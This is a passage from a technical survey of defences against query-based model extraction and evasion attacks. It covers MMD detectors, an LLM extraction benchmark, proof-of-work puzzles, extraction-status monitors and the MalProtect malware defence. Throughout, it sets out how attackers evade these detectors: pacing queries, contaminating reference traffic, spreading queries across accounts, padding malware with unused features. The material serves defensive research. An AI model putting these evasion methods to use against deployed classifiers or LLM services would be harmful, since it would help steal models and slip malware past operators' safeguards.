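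MMD² = [1 / *m*(*m* − 1)] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2 / *mn*] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

The first two sums leave out pairs of a query with itself. The kernel *k* measures how similar two embeddings are, and falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. MMD² is the average similarity within the reference batch, plus the average within the window, minus twice the average between them. If these averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.20. If the reference batch and the window come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and MMD² should be close to zero.

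Liu, Guo and Dong set the threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and taking the value that 95% of the scores stay below, which requires no examples of attacks. This threshold should flag about 5% of ordinary windows, but it flagged only 0.3%. The likely reason is that the detector averages each window's score over 20 reference batches, which removes much of the random variation, while the threshold comes from single comparisons. With one reference batch, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

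They tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones, and adapted six other methods to the same conditions. The table gives the average results for MMD and three of the others. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of ordinary traffic, allowing for how widely that traffic varies in each direction. SEAT checks for pairs of similar queries.

| Detector | Ordinary windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | At 100% |
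|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

PRADA did even worse under its original rules, flagging 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers.

Detection falls quickly at low shares because the signal depends on the square of the share. If a fraction *ρ* of the window consists of attack queries, then on average

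MMD²(window, ordinary) = *ρ*² × MMD²(attack, ordinary).

When attack queries make up 10% of a window, the signal is 1/100 of its full strength, and at 5% it is 1/400. Random variation is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so an attacker who halves the share of attack queries forces the defender to collect about four times as many queries. In a test on five of the pairings with a 5% share, the detection rate was 1.2% for windows of 100 queries and 74.4% for windows of 1,500.

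The invented campaign of 500 queries would make up a third of a 1,500-query window if it came from one account, and the detector would probably catch it. Spread evenly over a day with a million other queries, it would average less than one query per window, far too few for the test to detect.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. One attack sends random words, and a variant sends sentences from Wikipedia. At a 5% share, when ordinary users were asking SQuAD questions, a standard set about Wikipedia articles, the detector caught the random words 86% of the time but the Wikipedia sentences only 4% of the time. Atli and colleagues had seen the same pattern with pictures, where detection weakened as the attacker's data grew more similar to the defender's.

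Liu, Guo and Dong also tested two attackers who chose queries that looked more ordinary to the detector. On a film-review task, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% for one attacker and 78% for the other, but stayed at 100% at shares of 10% or more. The accuracy of the copies fell from 76% to 67% on a task where guessing would be right about half the time. Liu, Guo and Dong describe these attackers as representative, not as the strongest possible.

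#### Contaminated reference traffic

The detector also depends on past traffic being free of attacks. If a fraction *c* of the reference queries came from an attacker, the signal is proportional to (*ρ* − *c*)². A window with the same share of attack queries as the reference looks normal, and a clean window looks suspicious.

The measurements follow this formula closely. With 5% contamination, the detector caught 0.3% of windows in which 5% of queries were attacks and wrongly flagged 62.7% of clean windows. With 10% contamination, it caught none of the windows in which 10% of queries were attacks and flagged 93.9% of clean ones. An attacker who was already active when the operator collected the reference traffic could therefore hide the campaign and cause many false alerts. At 1% contamination, the false positive rate didn't change, but the detection rate for windows with 5% attack queries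 fell from 59.7% to 31.0%.

#### Unusual customers

The 0.3% false positive rate is probably too low for a detector that watches individual accounts. The test's ordinary windows were sampled randomly from the same collection as the reference traffic, but real customers differ from each other. A customer who sends only poodle images would produce a large MMD without doing anything wrong. Windows that mix many customers would reduce this problem, but they would also dilute the attack queries.

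### The October 2026 benchmark

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction attacks and ten defences for language models. The defences include three detectors, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, whose results are reported for two of the attacks, SeqKD and QEDKS. SeqKD takes its queries from a fixed pool, 80% of which is prompts that real users sent to chatbots. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups to the model's answers.

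Each attack sent 1,000 queries in 20 batches of 50. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had only four batches of ordinary queries for estimating false positives.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 (5%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

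The false positive rates are very unreliable because they come from only four ordinary batches. PRADA's 25% is one batch out of four, and a detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of these four. The thresholds are also uncertain because they come from only 16 batches.

The difference between the two attacks is far too large to be chance. The smaller batches are probably not the main reason MMD missed SeqKD, since Liu, Guo and Dong detected nearly all pure attack traffic with batches of 100 in their own tests. SeqKD's queries look like those of ordinary users because most of them originally came from ordinary users. Two of MMD's designers also worked on the study that reports this failure.

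Three other attacks, LoRD, SODA and GAD, take their queries from the same pool as SeqKD and differ only in how they train the copy. A detector that uses only queries can't distinguish the four attacks, so if it misses SeqKD, it should miss the others too.

SeqKD evaded detection without clearly producing worse copies than QEDKS. With one pair of models, SeqKD's copies averaged 61.1% on a set of standard tests, and QEDKS's averaged 59.1%. With the pair used for testing defences, QEDKS did better, averaging 63.3% to SeqKD's 57.6%.

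### A theoretical limit on watching queries

If attack queries follow exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, no detector can tell them apart. Ari Karchmer showed in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) that, for some classifiers, an attacker can succeed even without an exact match. He calls a defence observational if it tries to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries, as PRADA and the MMD test do. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops hostile clients from reconstructing it.

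Karchmer's main theorem concerns classifiers that can be computed by a decision tree whose size is polynomial in the number of features. If a certain cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these classifiers can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness.

The assumption is that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to find a secret string of zeros and ones from many clues. Each clue lists some random positions in the string and whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. You can find the string with simple algebra if every clue is true, but nobody knows a fast method for long strings if a random tenth of the clues are false. Karchmer needs a strong version of the assumption, in which the problem can't be solved even by some algorithms that run for a very long time, though less than exponentially long. Cryptographers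 consider this plausible, but nobody has proved it.

The proof relies on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. A covert learner disguises its queries so that no efficient test can distinguish them from random examples, but it can still use the answers to reconstruct the model. A defence that blocked the learner would also block honest clients who send random examples, and so would not be complete. The distributions of the two kinds of query may have a large total variation distance, but detecting the difference would take too much computation.

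Quiring and colleagues, too, worked with decision trees, which they protected by counting queries near the boundary. Their defence worked well against one attack. The theorem doesn't contradict that result, but it rules out a general guarantee that such a defence will stop every efficient attacker while leaving honest clients alone.

The theorem is much less informative about practical attackers. It doesn't cover neural networks in general, and it describes what happens as problems grow, not how many queries are needed to copy a particular classifier. The basic version of covert learning also imitates clients who send uniformly random strings of bits, which would stand out immediately among photographs or real programs. Karchmer extends the method to some other distributions with independent features, but only for classifiers that depend on very few features. This extension doesn't cover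 photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. The theorem also doesn't rule out defences that don't have to tell attackers from ordinary clients, such as charging for each query or limiting how many a client can send.

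## Query volume, coverage and cost

An operator can also count queries, regardless of what they look like. The count may include every query an account sends in a given period, or only those the service refuses or labels malicious. A more elaborate version estimates how much of the model the answers have revealed.

### How many queries a campaign needs

A limit on queries per account works best against attacks that need many queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports the median number of queries that each of five label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier needed to find a small enough change. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists typical query budgets for model extraction. The last column below shows how long one account would need under a hypothetical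 limit of 1,000 queries a day.

| Campaign | Queries | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Malware evasion | Usually 100 or fewer | Less than 1 |
| Image evasion with labels only | 328 to 9,731 | 1 to 10 |
| Extraction with pictures like the training data | Up to 25,000 | Up to 25 |
| Extraction with unrelated photographs | 1,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 50 |
| Extraction by altering a few real pictures | 10,000 to 150,000 | 10 to 150 |
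| Extraction with synthetic pictures only | 2 million to 20 million | 2,000 to 20,000 |

The limit would stop an attacker who has only synthetic pictures, but a malware attacker would never reach it. If the hypothetical service with a million ordinary queries a day had 10,000 customers, each would average 100 queries a day, as many as a whole malware campaign. Any limit low enough to catch the campaign would also block a large share of the customers.

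Real limits are much looser. In 2023, according to the policies that Debenedetti and colleagues cite, Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and Facebook allowed 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter's daily limit would have allowed seven runs of RayS, the fastest of their image attacks.

An attacker with the right data can also extract a model with few queries. In one test by Dziedzic and colleagues, an attacker with relevant but unlabelled images needed only 100 queries to build a copy that read handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Reading handwritten digits is an easy task, and harder tasks took thousands of queries.

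Even a large number of queries is weak evidence of intent. After 10,000 queries to the digit classifier, an attacker using unrelated photographs had a copy that was 98.7% accurate, and a user who sent ordinary digits could have trained one that was 98.4% accurate. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that query count alone doesn't work as an indicator.

### Refused queries

Debenedetti and colleagues explain that a refused query is worse for an attacker than an accepted one, because submitting content that the classifier labels as bad can lead to throttling, suspension or a ban. Evasion campaigns draw many refusals, since the attacker starts with content the classifier already labels as bad. When Debenedetti and colleagues counted each query that received the label to be evaded as a refusal, the attacks they ran on ImageNet had between 50% and 84% of their queries refused. RayS had 244 of its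 328 queries refused, while a customer with a refusal rate of 1% would have about three refused in the same number of queries.

The contrast should be even greater for malware. If the attacker stops at the first "benign" answer, every earlier answer was "malware", so a campaign of 100 queries produces 99 malicious labels. Counting these labels could therefore expose a campaign far too short to stand out by volume.

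Counting malicious queries only works if ordinary customers rarely send malicious content. A security company that submits suspicious files all day would have a higher count than most attackers. Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, which charged the same for every query because customers send it such images in normal use.

Debenedetti and colleagues modified existing attacks so that 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer of their queries were refused. Most of the modified attacks needed more queries in total, some hundreds of times more, so an operator who also counts total queries could still notice them. But one version of RayS had 1.8 times fewer refusals and also slightly fewer accepted queries.

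### The extraction warning

Refusals are a weak sign of extraction, because the attacker wants answers of every kind. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) instead estimate how much of a model a user could reconstruct from the answers received so far. Their monitor gives each user an extraction status as a percentage and warns the model's owner when it passes a chosen threshold. They designed the monitor for decision trees and offer two ways to calculate the status.

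#### Information gain

In the information-gain method, the monitor does what an attacker would do and trains its own decision tree on the user's queries and answers. It then tests how well this tree sorts a validation set, a sample of labelled records from the owner. The measure of disorder is entropy. If a share *p*ᵢ of the records in a set *S* belongs to class *i*,

Entropy(*S*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

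Entropy is zero when all the records belong to one class and highest when the classes are equally common. A tree *T* divides *S* among its leaves. If leaf *l* receives the subset *S*ₗ, the information gain is the resulting drop in entropy,

IG(*S*, *T*) = Entropy(*S*) − Σ (|*S*ₗ| / |*S*|) Entropy(*S*ₗ), over all leaves *l*,

and the status compares the monitor's tree with the owner's:

status = 100 × IG(*S*, monitor's tree) / IG(*S*, owner's tree).

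Suppose the validation set has 50 records in each of two classes, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The monitor's tree sorts them into two leaves, each with 40 records of one class and 10 of the other. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.72, so the information gain is 0.28. If the owner's tree produces leaves that split 45 to 5, its gain is 0.53, and the user's status is the ratio of the two gains, 52%.

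Kesarwani and colleagues found that this status was too high early in the attack that Quiring and colleagues later defended against, which searches for the edges of each leaf. They attribute this to the monitor's tree using all the queries, while the attacker adds a leaf to the copy only once its edges are known. The formula may also contribute to the error, because it gives a tree a higher score for splitting the validation set into small pure groups, even if the tree labels those groups wrongly. They used 5% to 10% of each dataset for validation, which is only about 20 to 40 records for their dataset of 412. A tree with many leaves could separate that few records almost perfectly by chance.

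#### Coverage of the input space

For each leaf of the owner's tree, the other method stores only the lowest and highest value of every feature among the user's queries that reached that leaf, so the monitor doesn't need the old queries. These values define a box inside the leaf. Because the leaf is itself a box, a user who knows that two points share a leaf also knows the label of everything in the box between them. BigML, the service in the test, identified the leaf in its answers, so users knew when two points shared one.

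The monitor multiplies the box's side lengths to get its volume, adds up the volumes for each class, and divides by the total volume of that class in the owner's tree. It then weights the result by how common the class is:

status = Σ *p*ᵢ × (volume covered in class *i* / total volume of class *i*).

If a class consists of one leaf measuring 10 by 4, and the user's queries there span 6 by 2, the user has covered 12/40, or 30%, of the class. If this class makes up 60% of the data and the user has covered 10% of the only other class, the status is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%.

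In the tests, this status followed the accuracy of the attacker's copy more closely than information gain did. It can still understate what a user has learned. A user who has sent one query to every leaf knows every leaf's label, but a single query gives a box with zero volume, so the status is 0%. A user whose queries span 90% of a leaf's width in each of ten features gets credit for only 35% of its volume. The method also can't handle categorical features, which ruled it out for one of the four datasets.

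#### Colluding users

To check for collusion, the monitor looks for the group of *k* users who together know the most. Comparing every group soon becomes impossible, because 10,000 users can form about 8 × 10¹⁷ groups of five. The monitor therefore starts with the user who has the highest status and repeatedly adds the user who raises the group's status most. For a group of five, this takes about 50,000 comparisons, but it may miss the group that knows the most.

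Kesarwani and colleagues simulated ten users who attacked the same tree at the same time by searching for the edges of its leaves. After 1,000 queries from each user, the coverage method gave these results:

| Users in the group | Queries from the group | Extraction status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 28% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 51% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 69% |

A monitor with a threshold of 50% would miss each of these users individually but flag any group of three or more. The larger groups also sent more queries, so the table doesn't show that splitting the same number of queries across five accounts reveals more than sending them all from one. The users seem to have duplicated some of each other's work. If each had covered a random 28% of the space, three users would have covered about 63% and five about 81%.

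A high group status isn't evidence that the users are working together. The monitor always finds some group that knows the most, and on a busy service five large, unrelated customers could easily exceed the threshold. Kesarwani and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker but no ordinary customers, so the false positive rate is unknown. The monitor would also miss evasion campaigns, because an attacker who sends hundreds of variants of one file covers very little of the input space.

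### Proof of work

For neural networks, which have no leaves to measure, Dziedzic and colleagues estimate how much an answer reveals in another way. They split the training data into separate parts and train a network, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers vote on the label of every query. The answer reveals little about any particular part of the data when nearly all the teachers agree, and more when they are divided. This measure, the privacy cost, comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output discloses about the data behind it.

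The calculation adds random noise to the votes and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. If *n*₁ is the winner's vote, *n*ᵢ the vote for another class and *σ* the strength of the noise, the probability is at most

½ Σ erfc((*n*₁ − *n*ᵢ) / 2*σ*), over all other classes *i*,

where erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from zero. With 250 teachers and *σ* = 10, as in their test on digits, a vote of 240 to 10 gives practically zero and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 24%.

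Dziedzic and colleagues make accounts with a high total privacy cost spend computing time on their queries, instead of banning them. Before releasing an answer, the server sends the user a puzzle based on Hashcash, a system for deterring floods of unwanted requests. The user has to find a string that, when added to the server's text, produces a hash beginning with a certain number of zero bits. Finding a hash with *k* zeros takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution by computing a single hash.

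The server sets the puzzle's difficulty by comparing the account's total privacy cost with the total expected from an ordinary user after the same number of queries. If the absolute difference is *x*, the puzzle should take time proportional to 1.0075ˣ, which doubles with every 93 units. Because the difference is absolute, customers whose queries are unusually easy also get harder puzzles. For the attackers in the test, this formula would give much longer times than Dziedzic and colleagues report, so they presumably capped or scaled the times.

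The measured times, in seconds, were:

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, digits | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 98.4% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs, digits | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| Attacker with synthetic pictures, digits | 2 million | 14,375 | 276,904 | 95.2% |
| Ordinary user, CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 148.3 | 182.4 | 65.7% |
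| Attacker with unrelated photographs, CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 148.3 | 23,921 | 64.0% |
| Attacker with relevant pictures, CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 131.8 | 163.0 | 91.7% |

Proof of work made ordinary users wait 14% to 23% longer, while attackers with unrelated photographs needed 161 to 289 times as long. The attacker with relevant pictures waited only 24% longer, about the same as an ordinary user, and built by far the best CIFAR-10 copy. Proof of work, like out-of-distribution scores, is therefore weak against attackers who have relevant pictures.

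Solving the puzzles also costs little money. The attacker who used unrelated photographs needed about six hours to solve those for the digit classifier, which would cost about 30 cents at five cents per hour of processor time. An attacker with several computers could solve puzzles for several accounts at once.

An adaptive attacker can further reduce the time needed to copy a model. Dziedzic and colleagues tested one who knew the exact privacy cost of each query and chose queries with low values from an unrelated photo collection. With a simpler version of the privacy cost, this cut the attacker's time roughly in half on digits and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the time fell from 247,506 seconds to 254, slightly less than an ordinary user's, and the copy was still 88.3% accurate. Few attackers could use this method, because calculating the exact privacy cost requires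 the whole training set.

A puzzle is a milder penalty for customers than a ban, and the answers stay correct, unlike those from adaptive misinformation. But a customer whose pictures have drifted might look like the attacker who uses unrelated photographs, and face hours of puzzles. The operator also needs more computation, because every teacher has to process every query. Answering 64 queries took two to nine times as long with the privacy calculation as without it.

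The total is kept per account, so an attacker could also reset it by opening a new one. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest pricing each query separately, so that extra accounts would save the attacker nothing, but they did not test this.

### Pacing and the length of the history

Indicators that compare queries with each other can only use the queries that the operator still has. MalProtect, for example, keeps the latest 10,000 queries from all users. On a service that receives 1,000,000 queries a day, these cover

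10,000 / 1,000,000 × 24 hours = 14.4 minutes.

An attacker who spreads 100 queries evenly over a day sends one every 14.4 minutes, so the history holds about one of them at a time. At half that rate, each query has usually dropped out of the history before the next one arrives, so there is no earlier query to compare it with. At this slower pace, a malware campaign takes two days, and the image attacks in the ImageNet test would take between one week and six months.

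Rashid and Such acknowledge that a spaced-out attack might evade MalProtect. They consider it less practical because the attacker would have to know the size of the history and accept the delay. But an attacker who doesn't know the size can wait longer, and the delay may not matter when there are so few queries to send.

The obvious remedy is to keep a longer query history, but this takes more memory than Rashid and Such report. They give 0.08 MB for 10,000 queries, or eight bytes per query, which is far too little for a program with thousands of features. They also give the same figure for all three of their datasets, although the number of features ranges from 10,000 to 58,975. Eight bytes is the usual size of a reference to an item in memory, so the figure probably leaves out the queries themselves. At one bit per feature, a query from DREBIN, the dataset with 58,975 features, needs about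 7.4 kilobytes.

The table below uses that size. Rashid and Such found that checking time grows in proportion to the history, so the table scales up the longest time they measured on DREBIN, 0.6 seconds.

| Queries kept | Time covered at a million a day | Storage | Longest check of one new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.4 minutes | 74 MB | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | 7.4 GB | 1 minute |
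| 30,000,000 | 30 days | 221 GB | 30 minutes |

The amount of storage is manageable, and storing only the features that are present would reduce it. The main obstacle is checking time. If a new query arrives every 0.09 seconds and checking it against a one-day history takes a minute, about 700 machines would be needed. A powerful graphics processor reduced the time to check a query against 10,000 stored queries to between 0.21 and 0.41 seconds, but a one-day history would still require hundreds of machines.

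Blacklight's fingerprints are easier to search. Li, Shan and colleagues suggest indexing each one by its hashes, so the server retrieves only earlier queries that share a hash, and the average search time barely depends on the length of the history. If each of the 50 hashes takes 32 bytes, a month of fingerprints needs 48 GB. But a longer history also produces more accidental matches.

Running totals avoid the problem because they don't require keeping old queries. An operator can keep an account's refusal count for years in a few bytes. The coverage summary of Kesarwani and colleagues needs two numbers for each feature in each leaf, or about 16 kilobytes for a tree with 100 leaves and ten features, however many queries the user has sent. Slowing down doesn't lower either total, so a patient attacker would have to use more accounts.

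## Combining indicators: the MalProtect malware defence

Every indicator described so far misses some attackers. But a change that lowers an attacker's score on one indicator often raises it on another, so a defender who watches several may catch a campaign that a single indicator would miss. The defender then needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision.

### Ways to combine scores

The simplest rule raises an alarm when any indicator passes its threshold. Stricter rules wait until several indicators agree. Suppose three indicators each flag 60% of campaign queries and 1% of ordinary ones, with independent errors. On the invented service with a million ordinary queries a day, the rules would perform as follows:

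| Indicators that must agree | Campaign queries flagged | Ordinary queries flagged | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 93.6% | 2.97% | 29,701 |
| At least two | 64.8% | 0.03% | 298 |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.0001% | 1 |

Requiring two of the three does better than a single indicator on both counts. Real indicators are rarely independent, though. A customer with unusual programs may trigger all three, and if the indicators are always wrong on the same queries, every rule gives the same 60% and 1%.

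Some detectors apply their indicators one after the other. Lee and colleagues examine the classifier's scores only for queries that already resemble each other, so both indicators must agree. Because the second test runs on a small part of the traffic, it doesn't have to be fast, but it can't catch an attack that the first test missed.

A threshold also discards information, because a score just above it counts as much as an extreme one. A weighted sum keeps the size of each score *S*ᵢ and multiplies it by a weight *w*ᵢ:

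*T* = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*S*ₖ.

The defender raises an alarm when *T* is too high. A sum of squares works similarly but gives extreme scores more influence. Rashid and Such object that the defender has to choose the weights by hand, and that a fixed formula can't pick up patterns in the data. Hand-picked settings are common in stateful defences. Hooda and colleagues note that designers usually choose thresholds because they happen to work well in tests.

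The alternative is a decision model, a small classifier that takes the scores as its input and learns from examples whether an attack is in progress. The simplest kind, logistic regression, computes

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*S*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*S*ₖ.

This is still a weighted sum, but the training examples determine the weights. A neural network can also learn how indicators interact, for example that a high similarity score matters only when the program also looks unfamiliar. Both need labelled examples of attacks and may do badly on attacks unlike those examples.

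### Where MalProtect sits

MalProtect sits in front of a malware classifier that returns only "malware" or "benign". It adds each new query to the shared history of 10,000 queries and computes six scores for it. A decision model then uses these scores to detect attacks. If it detects none, MalProtect passes the query to the classifier. Otherwise, MalProtect itself returns "malware".

The attacker therefore sees a run of failures and may never learn that a detector exists. An honest customer who triggers a false alarm sees a harmless program labelled as malware, with no hint that the verdict came from the detector. Rashid and Such mention other possible responses, such as banning the account or alerting an administrator, but leave the comparison to future work.

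*IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* described a stateful defence against query attacks on malware classifiers before MalProtect, which was presented as the first. The earlier defence, designed for malware on industrial internet-connected devices, uses two neural networks, a similarity encoder and a classifier, to judge sequences of queries, and has a reported detection rate of 93.1%. It depends on attack queries being highly similar, whereas MalProtect also uses signals unrelated to similarity.

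### The six indicators

MalProtect treats a yes-or-no feature as enabled if the program has it, and measures the distance between two programs as the number of features that differ between them.

| Indicator | Measurement for the new query | Point of comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d*, distance to the nearest query in the history | *D*, average distance between training programs | −(*d* − *D*) / *D* |
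| 2 | *m*, most enabled features shared with any one query in the history | *M*, average number shared by training programs | (*m* − *M*) / *M* |
| 3A | *n*, number of enabled features | *N*, average in the training data | (*n* − *N*) / *N* |
| 3B | *n*, as above | *L*, the mean of *n* in the history plus three standard deviations | (*n* − *L*) / *L* |
| 4A | *r*, autoencoder loss | *R*, highest loss in the training data | (*r* − *R*) / *R* |
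| 4B | *r*, as above | *K*, the mean of *r* in the history plus three standard deviations | (*r* − *K*) / *K* |

Indicator 1 is ordinary similarity detection. An attacker can defeat it by adding many unused features to a program, which increases the distance between queries without changing what the program does, whereas a comparable change to a photograph would ruin the picture. Indicator 2 is meant to catch this evasion through the features that successive queries share. The features the malware needs to work stay enabled throughout the campaign, however many others the attacker adds.

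Indicators 3A and 3B respond to the additions themselves. Indicators 4A and 4B use the autoencoder's loss, which measures how badly it reproduces a program and is higher for unfamiliar kinds of program. If the highest loss in the training data is 0.05 and a query's loss is 0.08, indicator 4A is 0.6.

Rashid and Such state that every score lies between 0 and 1, but their formulas don't guarantee this. Indicator 1 can't exceed 1, but it is negative when the nearest earlier query is farther away than *D*. The other five can fall to −1 and rise well above 1. A decision model can learn from scores on any scale, so these wider ranges don't invalidate the results. They would matter to anyone who added up the scores by hand, because the indicator with the widest range would dominate the total. In a sum of squares, a strongly negative score would count as evidence of an attack.

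The scores also have different zero points. Indicator 1 compares the smallest of up to 10,000 distances with an average distance, and indicator 2 compares a maximum with an average, so most ordinary programs will get positive scores on both. Indicator 4A compares a query with the most extreme training program, so an ordinary query almost always scores below zero. A decision model can learn these offsets, but those of indicators 1 and 2 shift as the history grows, because a longer history is more likely to contain a close match. An operator who enlarged the history would therefore need to retrain the model.

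Only four of the six indicators use the query history. The other two, 3A and 4A, compare each query with just the training data, so they would give a file the same score if no other queries had come before it.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data has an average distance of 60, with averages of 20 shared features and 50 enabled features. In the history, the number of enabled features has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so *L* is 80. An attacker sends a program with 70 features that differs from an earlier query in six features and shares 66 with it. The attacker then adds 40 features to it and sends it again. The table compares these two queries with two from honest customers.

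| Query | Enabled features | Distance to nearest | Features shared | S1 | S2 | S3A | S3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, small change | 70 | 6 | 66 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 | −0.125 |
| Attacker, 40 features added | 110 | 40 | 70 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.375 |
| Customer with an unrelated app | 55 | 40 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.31 |
| Developer with a new version of a large app | 110 | 4 | 108 | 0.93 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.375 |

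Adding the features to evade the similarity indicator lowers S1 from 0.9 to 0.33, the same as for the customer with an unrelated app, so a detector that used only distance would now miss the attacker. But the other three scores rise, making the query more suspicious overall. With equal weights, the sum of the four scores increases from 3.5 to 4.4, compared with 0.6 for the unrelated app.

The developer scores 6.9, more than either attack query. Large programs share more features because they have more features, and two versions of one program share nearly all of them. Only the autoencoder could distinguish this customer from an attacker, by recognising the app as ordinary. If all indicators have equal weight, the developer's total falls below the second attack query's only if indicator 4A is at least 2.5 points lower for the developer. A decision model could learn to give 4A more weight than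 the other indicators.

Indicators 3B and 4B are also weaker because the history includes the attacker's own queries. If 100 of the 10,000 stored queries have 110 features, *L* rises from 80 to about 85, and S3B for another such query falls from 0.375 to 0.29. With 1,000 such queries, *L* rises to 117 and S3B becomes negative. One short malware campaign would do little harm, but a large number of queries, or several campaigns at once, could make strange programs look normal. The MMD test fails in the same way when its reference traffic contains attacks.

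### How the decision models learn

Rashid and Such built two versions of MalProtect, one with logistic regression and one with a neural network. For each dataset, they filled the history with random training programs, sent the system a mixture of legitimate queries and attacks, and recorded the six scores and whether the system was under attack at the time. This gave somewhat more than 1,000 labelled examples, and they used 80% of them for training. A company with records of real attacks could use those instead.

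The two versions performed about equally well, although the logistic regression has seven parameters and the neural network, with the layers listed in the paper, has about 11,300. A simple weighted sum seems to have been enough for these attacks, but the network may have had too few examples to learn anything more subtle.

Rashid and Such made the synthetic attack examples themselves, from the same dataset as the test, which limits what the results can show. A decision model could have learned patterns specific to those attacks as well as the general signs of a campaign. A fairer test would be to train the model on one family of attacks and measure how well it detects another. In a similar test, GWAD detected two image attacks that were not in its training data.

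A decision model's output also depends on how common attacks were in its training examples. If half the examples came from attacks, an output of 50% would mean that the scores are equally likely during an attack and in ordinary use. In the invented service, where a campaign of 500 queries makes up 0.05% of a day's traffic, a query with that output would have only a 0.05% chance of belonging to the campaign. The output would have to be 99.95% for the chance to be even. An operator should therefore set the alarm threshold using real traffic instead of accepting the default of 50%.

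### Which indicators matter most

Rashid and Such used SHAP, a method that measures how much each input contributes to a model's output, to find the average influence of each indicator. Indicator 4A, the autoencoder loss compared with the training data, had the most influence in both decision models and on all three datasets. The other indicators, including the similarity indicators, had fairly even influence.

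Later work on a different attack supports their view that similarity is a weak signal for malware. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) presents MalGuise, which modifies Windows malware, and tests it against three fuzzy-hashing tools. These tools produce similar fingerprints for similar files, and their database contained every original malware sample. At a false positive rate of 1%, more than half the attacks succeeded, and at 0.1% nearly all did. The test compared finished files with their originals rather than comparing a campaign's queries with each other, but it shows that modified malware can look quite unlike its source.

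Because the leading indicator, 4A, doesn't use the query history, MalProtect is less stateful in practice than its design suggests. An attacker can't lower the 4A score by waiting between queries or using more accounts, and the indicator can respond to the first strange query. But out-of-distribution scores generally miss inputs that resemble the training data, and MalProtect shares this weakness.

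The ranking is less certain because some indicators carry identical information while the history stays the same. In the worked example, S3A is *n*/50 − 1 and S3B is *n*/80 − 1, so each can be calculated from the other. Indicators 4A and 4B are related in the same way. A model can give weight to either indicator in such a pair, so their relative importance means little. The results therefore support the importance of the autoencoder as a whole better than they support ranking 4A above 4B.

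SHAP also describes how a trained model behaves, not how well it would do without a particular indicator. A better test of whether the history is worth storing would be to remove the four indicators that use it and rerun the attacks.

### The test set-up

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on three collections of programs, with equal numbers of malicious and benign ones:

| Dataset | Programs | Used from each class | Features | Malware samples attacked |
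|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | Android apps from 2017 and 2018 | 15,778 | 10,000 | 234 |
| SLEIPNIR | Windows programs | 19,696 | 22,761 | 230 |
| DREBIN | Android apps from 2010 to 2012 | 5,560 | 58,975 | 229 |

For AndroZoo, they counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs had flagged it and as benign if none had. They discarded apps with one to three flags, the ones a real service would find hardest to judge.

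The MalProtect paper combined the defence with six classifiers that already had some protection against adversarial inputs. These included StratDef and two classifiers that take votes from several models. In a majority vote, most of the models have to agree on "malware", while in a veto vote one is enough.

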